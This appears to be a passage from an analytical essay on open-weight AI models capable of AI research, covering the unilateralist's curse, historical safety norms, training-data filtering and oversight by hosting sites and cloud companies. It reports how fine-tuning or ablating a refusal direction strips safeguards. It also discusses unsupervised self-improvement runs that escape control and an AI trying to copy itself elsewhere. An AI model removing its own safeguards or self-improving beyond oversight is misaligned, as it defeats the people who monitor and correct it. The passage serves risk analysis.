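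Adapting models would probably speed up first, because it takes a lot of skill but few chips. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned more than 1,000 models for their study. If each had taken 24 hours on one chip, a university with 64 chips could have run them all in 16 days. Training LLaMA-65B on 64 A100s would have taken about 22 months. Copies of an AI researcher could plan the 1,000 small runs, write the code and compare the results, but they could shorten the large run only by finding a more efficient way to train.

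Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can already do part of this work, as their scores on PostTrainBench show. In that test, agents attempt roughly the task that the Alpaca and Vicuna teams did by hand.

The memo's prediction could come closer to the truth in these conditions. Sernau expected many small improvements to add up to a large one, but in 2023 the improvements did not make the models better at finding the next improvement. The holder of a model that does research could fine-tune it for research, then use the better version to find further improvements. How far this would go depends on whether small experiments can find improvements that still work at a larger scale. DAPO is modest evidence that they sometimes can.

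It would also depend on how well the agents check their work. Thousands of holders of the weights could produce many more claims like "90% of ChatGPT's quality", and AI judges could accept them for the same bad reasons GPT-4 did. Agents that ran targeted tests, as Gudibande and colleagues did, could discard most of these claims with little effort.

Holders of open weights could make more discoveries without getting closer to the leading laboratories. A closed laboratory can read a published method the day it appears and try it with far more chips, while outsiders may never see what the laboratory finds. Holders would narrow the gap only if they found methods that the laboratory's own AI researchers had missed, or that helped people with few chips more than people with many, as QLoRA did.

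## The unilateralist's curse among thousands of holders

Most people who downloaded LLaMA could make a bad decision without affecting anyone else. If a downloaded model could do AI research, one holder's bad decision might affect everybody, even if thousands of other holders had decided well. This is a case of the *unilateralist's curse*. When many well-meaning people can each take an action alone, it will happen if just one of them overestimates its value enough to act.

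*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two sent from England, saying that a few "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and the restraint of everyone else did not prevent it.

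### From one person's error to the group's

In the model, N agents all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of an act, and the act happens if any one of them thinks its value is positive. The chance of a mistake follows in four steps:

1. The act's true value is V, and each agent's estimate is V plus a random error. The errors average zero, and the unit of value is their standard deviation, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth.
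2. Suppose the act is harmful, with V = −3. An agent goes ahead only if their error is above +3. With normally distributed errors, the chance of this is p = 0.00135, or about 1 in 740.
3. Each agent holds back with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N.
4. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| True harm (standard deviations) | One agent | 5 agents | 100 agents | 5,000 agents |
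|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 58% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 11% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.7% | 12.6% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 15% |

Nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or biased towards action. As the group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate gets further from it, and the highest estimate determines what happens. If the act is good, this matters little, because someone will almost certainly do it.

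The results depend heavily on how common very large errors are. If errors are normally distributed, hardly anyone misjudges an act by four standard deviations. But if 1% of people would misjudge a self-improving AI badly enough to go ahead, however harmful it was, 100 deciders would be enough for a 63% chance that someone did. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, points out that nobody ever goes ahead if errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. No one has measured how errors are distributed among people who download AI models.

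### How many independent deciders there are

The judgements of 5,000 holders would be correlated, because the holders would read the same papers and follow the same arguments, and many would ask the same downloaded model for advice. The *effective number* of deciders is the number of independent deciders for whom the chance that somebody acts would be the same as for the 5,000 holders.

Suppose 5,000 holders consider an act that is harmful by three standard deviations, and part of each holder's error is shared by everyone. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors means the shared part accounts for half the variance.

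| Correlation between errors | Chance that someone acts | Effective number of deciders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 29% | About 260 |
| 0.8 | 7% | About 50 |

Correlation makes it less likely that anyone acts, but the average number of holders who act is 6.75 in every row. At a correlation of 0.8, usually no one acts, but when anyone does, about 100 holders act on average. The shared error could come from the downloaded model itself, if it underestimated the danger, and anyone trying to contain the results would face many runs at once.

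Differences in holders' resources also lower this chance. If only 60 to 300 of the 5,000 holders have enough computing power for serious research, it falls from 99.9% to between 8% and 33% with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, it is between 4% and 10%. A year later, with 150 to 750 capable holders, it would be 18% to 64% if errors were independent.

These figures assume that holders with hardware are no more optimistic than the rest, which may be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people can't carry out an initiative only because they judged it a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A holder who is enthusiastic about a self-improvement run is more likely to rent chips for one. Counting only holders who already have chips would leave out sceptics more often than enthusiasts, so the effective number would fall by less than the hardware figures suggest.

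### Deciding whether to release the weights

The unilateralist's curse could arise first among the developers who decide whether to release a research-capable model, and again among the people who download it.

Only a few developers face the first decision. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, each from a different Chinese company, as examples of capable open-weight models. According to *Beyond the Binary*, published by the Brussels centre CFG, developers have no shared standards for release and rely on their own judgement alone.

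With a dozen independent developers, a release that was harmful by three standard deviations would happen only 1.6% of the time, while one harmful by a single standard deviation would happen 87% of the time. So a small group is likely to avoid an obvious disaster but much less likely to avoid a release whose harm is moderate or hard to see. The formula doesn't show whether releasing a research-capable model would be harmful. Developers and governments disagree about that, and the curse arises when there is such disagreement.

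One developer's caution may only delay the release of a research-capable model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how people who are refused access to a model get a substitute through routes such as theft, distillation or a competitor's release. Each independent route has a constant yearly rate of success, and these rates add up. The same arithmetic applies to developers. If four of them would each release a research-capable model after two years on average, the first release comes after six months on average. If one of the four decides never to release, it comes after eight months.

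Commey notes that the assumption of independence rules out common shocks. An order from Beijing would be a common shock, because it could stop all four companies behind Hedlin's examples at once.

### Deciding whether to start a run

Anyone with a copy can make the second decision, which is whether to start an unsupervised self-improvement run. In such a run, the holder tells copies of the model to look for improvements, train them into a new version and repeat, without people checking each version. A well-meaning holder might do this to get a better medical research tool, believing that the risk of losing control of the model is negligible.

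In the model by Bostrom and colleagues, an act has the same value whoever does it, but a self-improvement run on eight rented chips is a different act from one on 10,000. The small run might produce a model slightly better at programming and endanger nobody. The formula therefore applies separately to each size of run, where N is the number of holders who could carry out a run of that size. For a run large enough to train a successor from scratch, N might be a few dozen. For one that only fine-tunes the existing model, N could be thousands, but the harm would probably be smaller.

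danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that holders can't start such a process at all. Current open-weight models aren't intelligent enough and can't work for long enough, and research takes more computing power than smaller laboratories have. The author, who works at a company that serves open-weight models, wants a halt to frontier development instead. The point about ability is about present models, so it doesn't apply to a scenario that assumes a better one. The point about computing power does, and is the main reason to expect a low effective number at first.

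A developer deciding whether to release a model may consider only what most users will do with it, but the outcome may depend on the most optimistic user with enough chips.

### Which remedies work among strangers

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* and describe three ways to follow it. Under the principle, people in a situation like this should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias.

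The first is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning. A dozen developers could do this before a release by showing one another their safety tests. Thousands of holders don't know who the others are, although they can publish what they find. Sharing can fail even in a small group, because people often still disagree after hearing the same facts, and because sometimes the information itself is dangerous, such as a method for making a model improve itself faster.

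The second is for each agent to adjust their own judgement. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Sensible bidders therefore offer less than their own estimate. Someone considering a risky act can likewise ask what it would mean if they were the only one in favour, and set a higher bar for acting.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an agent's estimate of an act's value should be before it acts. They assume that agents initially think the act is as likely to be good as bad, and expect its true value to vary about as much as their errors do. With two agents, each should act only if its own estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations. With four, the threshold is 1. Extending the calculation to 5,000 agents gives a threshold of about 3.7. If all 5,000 used this threshold, an act that was harmful by one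 standard deviation would happen less than 1% of the time. A good act of the same size would still almost certainly happen, because at least one agent would overestimate its value enough to exceed the threshold.

The higher bar works only if everyone uses it. If 500 of the 5,000 holders ignored it and acted on any positive estimate, an act that was harmful by three standard deviations would still happen 49% of the time.

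*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post on the mathematics of the curse, objects that the original result requires naive agents. The post considers scientists who must each decide whether to write a potentially dangerous paper. A rational scientist knows that their choice matters only if nobody else writes the paper, and that the others' silence would suggest that they think it harmful. But if everyone stayed silent for this reason, silence would reveal nothing about what the others thought. The solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to write the paper only some of the time.

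With 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, the right frequency is about 15%. The table shows how often each method would lead to a harmful paper.

| How the 15 scientists decide | Chance that a harmful paper appears |
|---|---|
| Each acts on their own impression | 99% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% |
| Majority vote | 2% |

As the number of scientists grows, the first figure approaches 100%, while the second levels off at about 42%. The post therefore corrects the claim that disaster becomes certain as numbers grow, but its rational agents still do much worse than a simple vote. It cites experiments in which individual jurors adjusted in roughly this way, and a study finding that firms bid sensibly in federal auctions. Those firms had a lot of money at stake, whereas someone deciding whether to start a self-improvement run may never have heard of the problem.

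*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) gives some reason for hope where people can't communicate. It proves that if identical agents all follow the best shared strategy, none of them can improve the result by departing from it alone. The proof assumes that the agents have the same aims and are equally likely to see any piece of evidence, which would not be true of real holders.

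The third remedy is to defer to the group while keeping one's own opinion, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Agents can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority would vote in favor. American microbiologists used a version of this in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar the following year.

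The imagined vote is the most practical of these for strangers because nobody has to organise it. It works if the optimists realise they are unusually optimistic. A holder could easily find out from public debate whether most experts opposed unsupervised runs.

The result of a vote on releasing weights would depend on who took part. Most companies that train large open-weight models favour publishing them, so a vote among those able to release a model would probably approve the release. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest there may be good reasons to include people who would be affected but could not carry out the act themselves. They also warn that obeying national law can just move the curse to the level of countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the act will allow it.

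Agreements can have the reverse problem. If a treaty takes effect only when every country ratifies it, the country that most underestimates its value can block it, even if the treaty would benefit everyone. An agreement among developers to show restraint would have the same weakness if it required every developer's signature.

### Hostile holders and failed attempts

The curse concerns well-meaning people who make a mistake. Someone who wants to cause harm has made no such mistake, so sharing evidence with them would not help and could make things worse. In 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, someone used an open-source project to set up an agent called ChaosGPT with instructions to "destroy humanity". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reports that the agent researched nuclear weapons and posted tweets but could not do anything more dangerous.

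The same formula gives the chance that at least one holder is hostile, if p is instead the share of people with hostile aims. If 1 in 10,000 people had such aims, the chance of at least one among 5,000 holders would be 39%. Developers deal with this risk separately, by describing the attackers they are worried about and testing what a model would add to those attackers' abilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reviews how the major developers do this.

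Self-interest is a separate problem. In Commey's model, a private laboratory weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it would bear itself, so it might release a model even if it estimated the total harm correctly.

Another objection is that people would notice the first failures and react. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls the same formula naive for many AI systems within one company. A developer that catches one system trying to copy itself elsewhere can watch the others more closely. The outcome then depends on whether an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

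Suppose a self-improvement run is four times as likely to fail in a way that people notice as to escape control, and that the first noticed failure persuades everyone else to stop. The chance of an escape is then at most one in five, however many holders would have tried. This limit holds only if everyone stops, and nobody can make thousands of strangers stop the way a company can stop its own systems. Some holders might also continue because they conclude that the person who failed was careless.

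Others might also be able to limit the damage. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of July 2026, accepts that modified models are difficult to trace or reverse, but argues that giving defenders comparable models is better than a ban. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, expects closed models to stay about six months ahead and thinks the threat of a takeover by open-weight AI would be limited if companies had their own systems under control. It adds that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share human aims.

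In the formula, good defences reduce the harm from the act but don't necessarily make it less likely. Suppose there are 5,000 holders and defences cut the harm to the common good from three standard deviations to one. Somebody would still almost certainly go ahead, but the loss would be a third as large. With only 100 holders, the expected loss would rise from about 0.4 standard deviations to 1, because a smaller harm is much easier to misjudge. This result holds only if holders act on their first estimate, and it is a reason to improve their judgement as well as the defences.

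### When the dissenter is right

Deferring to the majority does harm when the majority is wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, lists others who acted against prevailing opinion, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a general rule of deference would slow progress. It also argues that in fields such as weapons technology, people understand the dangers and well-meaning mavericks are a minor factor.

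Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped to correct for their deference. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so that correction may no longer be needed. As a compromise, a commenter on the forum post suggested that people form their own views independently but use many people's views to make important decisions.

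Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society often catches individual mistakes later. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to find such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three.

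By this standard, releasing a research-capable model calls for more caution than most experiments done with it, because no one can recall the weights, whereas a later check can catch a faulty training method. An unsupervised run falls between the two, since its owner can switch it off only while the system remains under control. Waiting for others to agree delays a holder who is right about a run by some months, but a holder who goes ahead and is wrong may be unable to correct the mistake.

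Conformity can also strengthen groups that are already powerful. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine mafia bosses whose cartel lasts longer because each defers to the others. A few AI companies that agreed to act only by consensus might avoid a reckless release, but they would also more easily pursue their common interests against everyone else's. Including outsiders in the decision would reduce that danger but make agreement slower.

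## Safety norms when thousands of people hold a technology

A *safety norm* is a shared rule for avoiding harm that people mostly keep without a court forcing them to. Holders of a research-capable model would be following one if most of them refused to start unsupervised self-improvement runs and expected one another to refuse. Whether a norm holds depends largely on who sets it, who can break it and who notices a breach. When a hospital requires handwashing, managers set the rule, any doctor or nurse can break it, and colleagues may notice. For self-improvement runs, researchers might set the rule, anyone with enough chips could break it, and perhaps only the company renting out the chips could notice.

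Scientists, companies and hobbyists have faced the same problem with genetic engineering, made-to-order DNA, encryption and 3D-printed guns.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 a visiting student told the microbiologist Robert Pollack that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning an experiment with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). He feared what might happen if a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut carried such genes.

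In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules.

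The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of recombinant DNA research, issued guidelines for it in 1976. They don't have the force of law. But according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, an institution that takes any federal money for this research has to follow them in all such research, including privately funded projects. The NIH also required institutions to set up biosafety committees. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, each committee needs at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, so the people watching for breaches are not all colleagues of the researchers.

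There is no good count of how often researchers broke the guidelines, but one breach is well documented. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes how a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a carrier that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH's director had not yet certified. When the team learned of the mistake, their department head discussed it with the NIH's deputy director. The team then destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier that was technically inferior. The laboratory's directors announced the success in May without mentioning the breach. The researchers corrected their mistake although the public knew nothing about it, and the NIH's control over their funding gave them a strong reason to.

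Companies had less reason to listen to the NIH. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that some critics raised this problem at a public hearing in 1976. But institutions without government funding also came to use the guidelines, according to *Pathogen Security*. One likely reason is that Congress was considering stricter rules. Its members introduced 16 bills to regulate the research within a few years, though none became law.

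The guidelines also became easier to follow. The December 1978 version moved the burden of proof towards those who wanted special precautions, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* attributes the relaxation to a better understanding of the risks. The whole episode probably delayed the research by no more than two or three years, and people find it easier to keep a norm that is temporary and places little burden on them.

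*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) argues from this history that scientists can regulate themselves. The case of in vitro fertilisation research suggests that they do so more reliably when they depend on a funder. The US government would not fund that research, so private clinics continued it using fees and donations. Cook-Deegan concludes that this left the government unable to control or even monitor the work.

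### Made-to-order DNA and amateur biology

Anyone with a computer can design a DNA sequence, but most laboratories buy the physical DNA from specialist companies. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) reports that a gene-length piece takes about a week to arrive. Many thousands of customers can therefore now use the technology, while far fewer companies supply the DNA.

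DNA synthesis companies set the first safety norm themselves. In 2009 an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, began a scheme in which members check that customers are legitimate and compare orders with known dangerous sequences. The U.S. Government's draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), finalized in 2010, stated that compliance was voluntary. By one estimate, consortium members screen about 80% of the DNA that companies make worldwide.

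A covert test by Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found much worse compliance than that figure suggests. It ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Genetic Literacy Project (2024) reports that 36 of them shipped, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt calls this "surprisingly easy" even with companies that check their customers' orders. The test doesn't show how many companies skipped screening, because a company could have screened the order and still approved it. But a norm with nearly full membership can still fail to stop a determined customer.

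Competition makes the norm of screening DNA orders harder to keep. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes screening as inconsistent across the industry and warns that it takes up a growing share of costs as DNA gets cheaper. A company that skips it can charge less, although free software has made screening cheaper. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) argue in *Competitive Compliance* that governments should make screening mandatory, so that companies that screen don't lose business to those that don't. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends heavily on a guess about how likely a rare attack is.

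Groups of amateur biologists in North America and Europe drafted codes of ethics in 2011, and many hobbyists work in shared community laboratories where others can see what they are doing. Nobody has good figures on how many follow the codes. Someone working alone at home can ignore a code but still has to buy DNA, and many suppliers won't ship to a private address. Benchtop machines that make DNA could weaken this control unless their manufacturers build screening into them.

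### Encryption after PGP

Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps private a second key that decrypts it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary users encryption strong enough to worry governments. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet.

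US law at the time treated strong encryption as a munition that nobody could export without a licence. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally send abroad and scan. The government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials obtain the keys, but hardly anyone bought it. In 2000 the United States lifted most of its restrictions on exporting encryption.

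The government failed to establish a norm against spreading encryption because most of the people who could spread it thought the norm was wrong. Programmers saw encryption as protection against criminals and intrusive governments. They also didn't need a supplier, since any computer could run and copy encryption software.

The harm officials feared was slow to appear in court records. In 2001, US courts began counting wiretaps that encountered encryption, and they first reported in 2012 that it had kept investigators from reading the messages. These counts may understate the problem, because police have little reason to request a wiretap they expect to be useless. Law enforcement agencies complained much more once phones and messaging services encrypted data by default. But online banking and shopping depend on the same mathematics, and investigators can still break into a suspect's device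 or demand records from the companies that hold them.

### 3D-printed guns after 2013

In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed published files for 3D-printing the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department, citing export law, told the group to take them down. Copies had already spread to file-sharing sites, where they remained.

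Some suppliers had refused to help. The printer manufacturer Stratasys took back a machine it had leased to the group's founder in 2012, and the design-sharing site Thingiverse banned weapons. Such refusals have little effect when customers can easily go elsewhere, and in this case the founder found another printer and supporters found other websites.

No one has a reliable count of how many people have printed a working gun. American police recovered about 20,000 suspected homemade guns in 2021, roughly ten times as many as in 2016, but that total includes guns assembled from commercial kits. Kit sellers are easier to regulate than files. In March 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits as firearms, so their sellers must add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. Governments can also control ammunition, and that control is stronger in countries that require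 a licence to buy it.

### When a supplier can refuse

| Technology | Speed of spread | Safety norm | How well people kept it | Control that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Over several years, among specialist laboratories | A pause, then NIH guidelines | Everyone observed the pause; later breaches uncounted | Research funding |
| Made-to-order DNA | Thousands of customers, served within days | Suppliers screen orders | 36 of 38 suppliers shipped in a covert test | DNA suppliers |
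| Encryption | Across borders soon after release | No export without a licence | Programmers widely rejected it | Devices and companies that hold data |
| 3D-printed guns | About 100,000 downloads in two days | Some hosts and printer makers refuse weapons | Files stayed available | Kits, factory-made parts and ammunition |

The strongest norm was backed by a funder that could withdraw something researchers needed. DNA suppliers have the same power over their customers, but the covert test shows that they don't always recognise an order they should refuse. Encryption needed no scarce input, and people who wanted to print a gun could replace any supplier who turned them away. These cases suggest that a norm works best when people need something scarce, the few who supply it know what to look for, and none of them gains by being lax.

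Differences in how far people agreed about the danger could also explain these cases. Most biologists thought a pause was reasonable, while many programmers thought restricting encryption was harmful. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of a scarce input, and both probably matter. Holders of a research-capable model may disagree about its dangers as strongly as people disagreed about encryption.

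Model weights can spread as the encryption program PGP did, but large research projects also need computing power, which is scarce. A norm against very large unsupervised runs could therefore work somewhat like DNA synthesis screening, with cloud companies checking runs as DNA suppliers check orders. A norm against removing a model's refusals would be harder to enforce, much like the export rules on encryption, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals cheaply and in private.

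### Norms trained into the weights

A developer might try to build a norm into every copy of a model, usually by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that someone with enough data and further training can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only hope to make this laborious. In tests by outside researchers, the best defences against such changes hold out for several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. People have already published thousands of language models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

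Refusal training is fragile because it mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place, so a holder can restore the old ability without teaching the model anything new. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which apparently harmless fine-tuning made models behave in undesired ways that standard tests often missed.

Developers can instead try to stop the model from learning dangerous information at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by filtering the text used in training. They worked with "proxy" knowledge about biological threats, which is related to dangerous information but fairly harmless in itself. The experiment had four steps:

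1. They made a list of key terms and used it to flag documents in the training data. About 8% of the documents contained enough of these terms to count.
2. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document. In a milder version, for the last stage of training, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.
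3. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models differed in which documents the filters had removed.
4. They tested the models' knowledge, then tried to restore the missing part by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the biology test, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training did. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid the other safeguards in the comparison.

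In absolute terms, 10,000 steps take little computing power. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The project that produced their biology documents spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble.

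Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer a question when the researchers included a relevant passage with it. An additional safeguard made this harder, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The models were also small, about one four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3, and could not hold a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

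Later work has extended and questioned these results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model away from predicting such text. Their 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model with filtering alone did. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering removes more of the unwanted ability in larger models, though the largest model in that earlier work had only 1.8 billion parameters.

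*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. It describes a way to change an unfiltered model's weights so that the model gives the same answers but relearns more slowly than a filtered one. Part of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured may therefore come from how the weights happen to be arranged.

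Filtering has also had mixed results in practice. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data was ineffective, though they suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering. Deleting whole documents removes useful text along with the hazardous passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) instead examines filtering individual words and word fragments.

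### Why filtering does not suit research skill

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It works poorly for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests, because a model can show these tendencies without knowing particular facts.

Research skill is even harder to isolate. A model that can do AI research has to write code, use statistics, plan experiments and notice when a result looks wrong, and it learns these skills from text on almost every technical subject. A developer could delete every paper on machine learning and still have a model that programs and reasons well, and removing those skills would require deleting most other technical text too.

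The deletion would also be easy to reverse. Machine learning papers and code are free online, so a holder would have plenty of data for training the missing knowledge back in. Often the model wouldn't need training, because it could read the papers as it worked. The filtered biology models did this with short passages, and a capable research agent would be much better at it.

Hacking draws on both narrow knowledge and general ability. When Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, the model's score on the company's hacking test fell by only about a tenth. Much of its hacking skill probably came from general programming. If AI research overlaps even more with ordinary technical work, filtering the training data would reduce a model's research ability less than it reduced hacking skill.

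A developer could still leave out narrow items, such as records of its own unpublished training methods. Holders would lose some shortcuts but keep the ability to find new ones.

### Testing a modified model before release

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so testing only the version that a developer plans to publish is misleading. The developer can learn more by fine-tuning the model as a hostile user might, then measuring how dangerous the result is.

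OpenAI tested deliberately altered versions of gpt-oss, and Bengio and colleagues report that they did not reach the company's "high" threshold for dangerous ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* adds that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on one test of practical biology knowledge. DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published models that did about as well. OpenAI's researchers nonetheless concluded that releasing gpt-oss could make new biological capabilities available.

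When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

Developers often judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already do. This makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already public. But each release raises the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if every developer judged its own increase acceptable.

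To test for this capability, the developer would have to fine-tune the model to do AI research and then give it tools, hardware and several days to work. Several companies already list automated AI research among the threats they consider, while almost all published safety policies set thresholds for weapons and hacking. Nobody knows whether companies would keep to these policies under commercial pressure. Even a careful test can miss an ability that users later draw out with better methods. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

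In a staged release, the developer might first offer the model through its own service, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping part of the model on the developer's server while users run the rest. This would preserve some control but slow the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. All these arrangements end once the developer publishes the full weights.

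### Hosting sites and cloud companies

After a model is released, hosting sites become the most visible place to enforce a norm, since their terms let them remove models modified for harmful purposes. But Casper and colleagues report that sites can struggle to find these models among the huge number they host. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which is illegal in many countries and which hosting sites forbid. Almost universal condemnation has not stopped this use, because it requires only a model file and a modest computer.

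Better ways of tracing models could help a hosting site recognise altered copies of a banned model when someone uploads them. Researchers can sometimes infer from the weights alone which models descend from which. Developers can also place hidden marks in the weights, but these have to survive later changes. Tracing only helps with copies that people share openly, not those kept on private servers.

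A site can also ask users to identify themselves before downloading a model. Meta required approval to download LLaMA, but the weights leaked, which showed that one person can defeat this kind of control by sharing the files publicly.

Cloud companies have more power over large projects because they supply the scarce chips and know how many each customer rents. But they generally don't inspect what customers' programs do, and many businesses would leave if they did. A cloud company might notice that a customer had run 1,000 chips continuously for a month without knowing whether the customer was training a medical model or the next version of an automated AI researcher.

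Cloud companies could adopt a norm like the DNA suppliers', asking customers who rent very large numbers of chips how they plan to use them and checking the answers. This would have the same weaknesses as DNA screening. Some customers would lie or split a project among several companies, and a company that asked no questions could win business from those that did. The norm also wouldn't cover people who run the models on their own chips.

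## What defenders and safety researchers gain

Norms and cloud companies can restrain only some of the people who hold a research-capable model. Other holders would use the same weights to protect people, and many supporters of open release expect this help to outweigh the harm. Their case combines four claims, any of which could be true without the rest:

- Researchers can study the internals of a model they hold.
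- Many groups, not just a few companies, can automate safety research.
- Defenders can find and repair flaws without a supplier's permission.
- Power becomes less concentrated.

### Studying a model's internals

A customer of a closed model sees only its answers, but someone with a model's weights can record the numbers it computes while processing a request, change some of them, and see how the answer changes.

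In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model, they found one consistent difference that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

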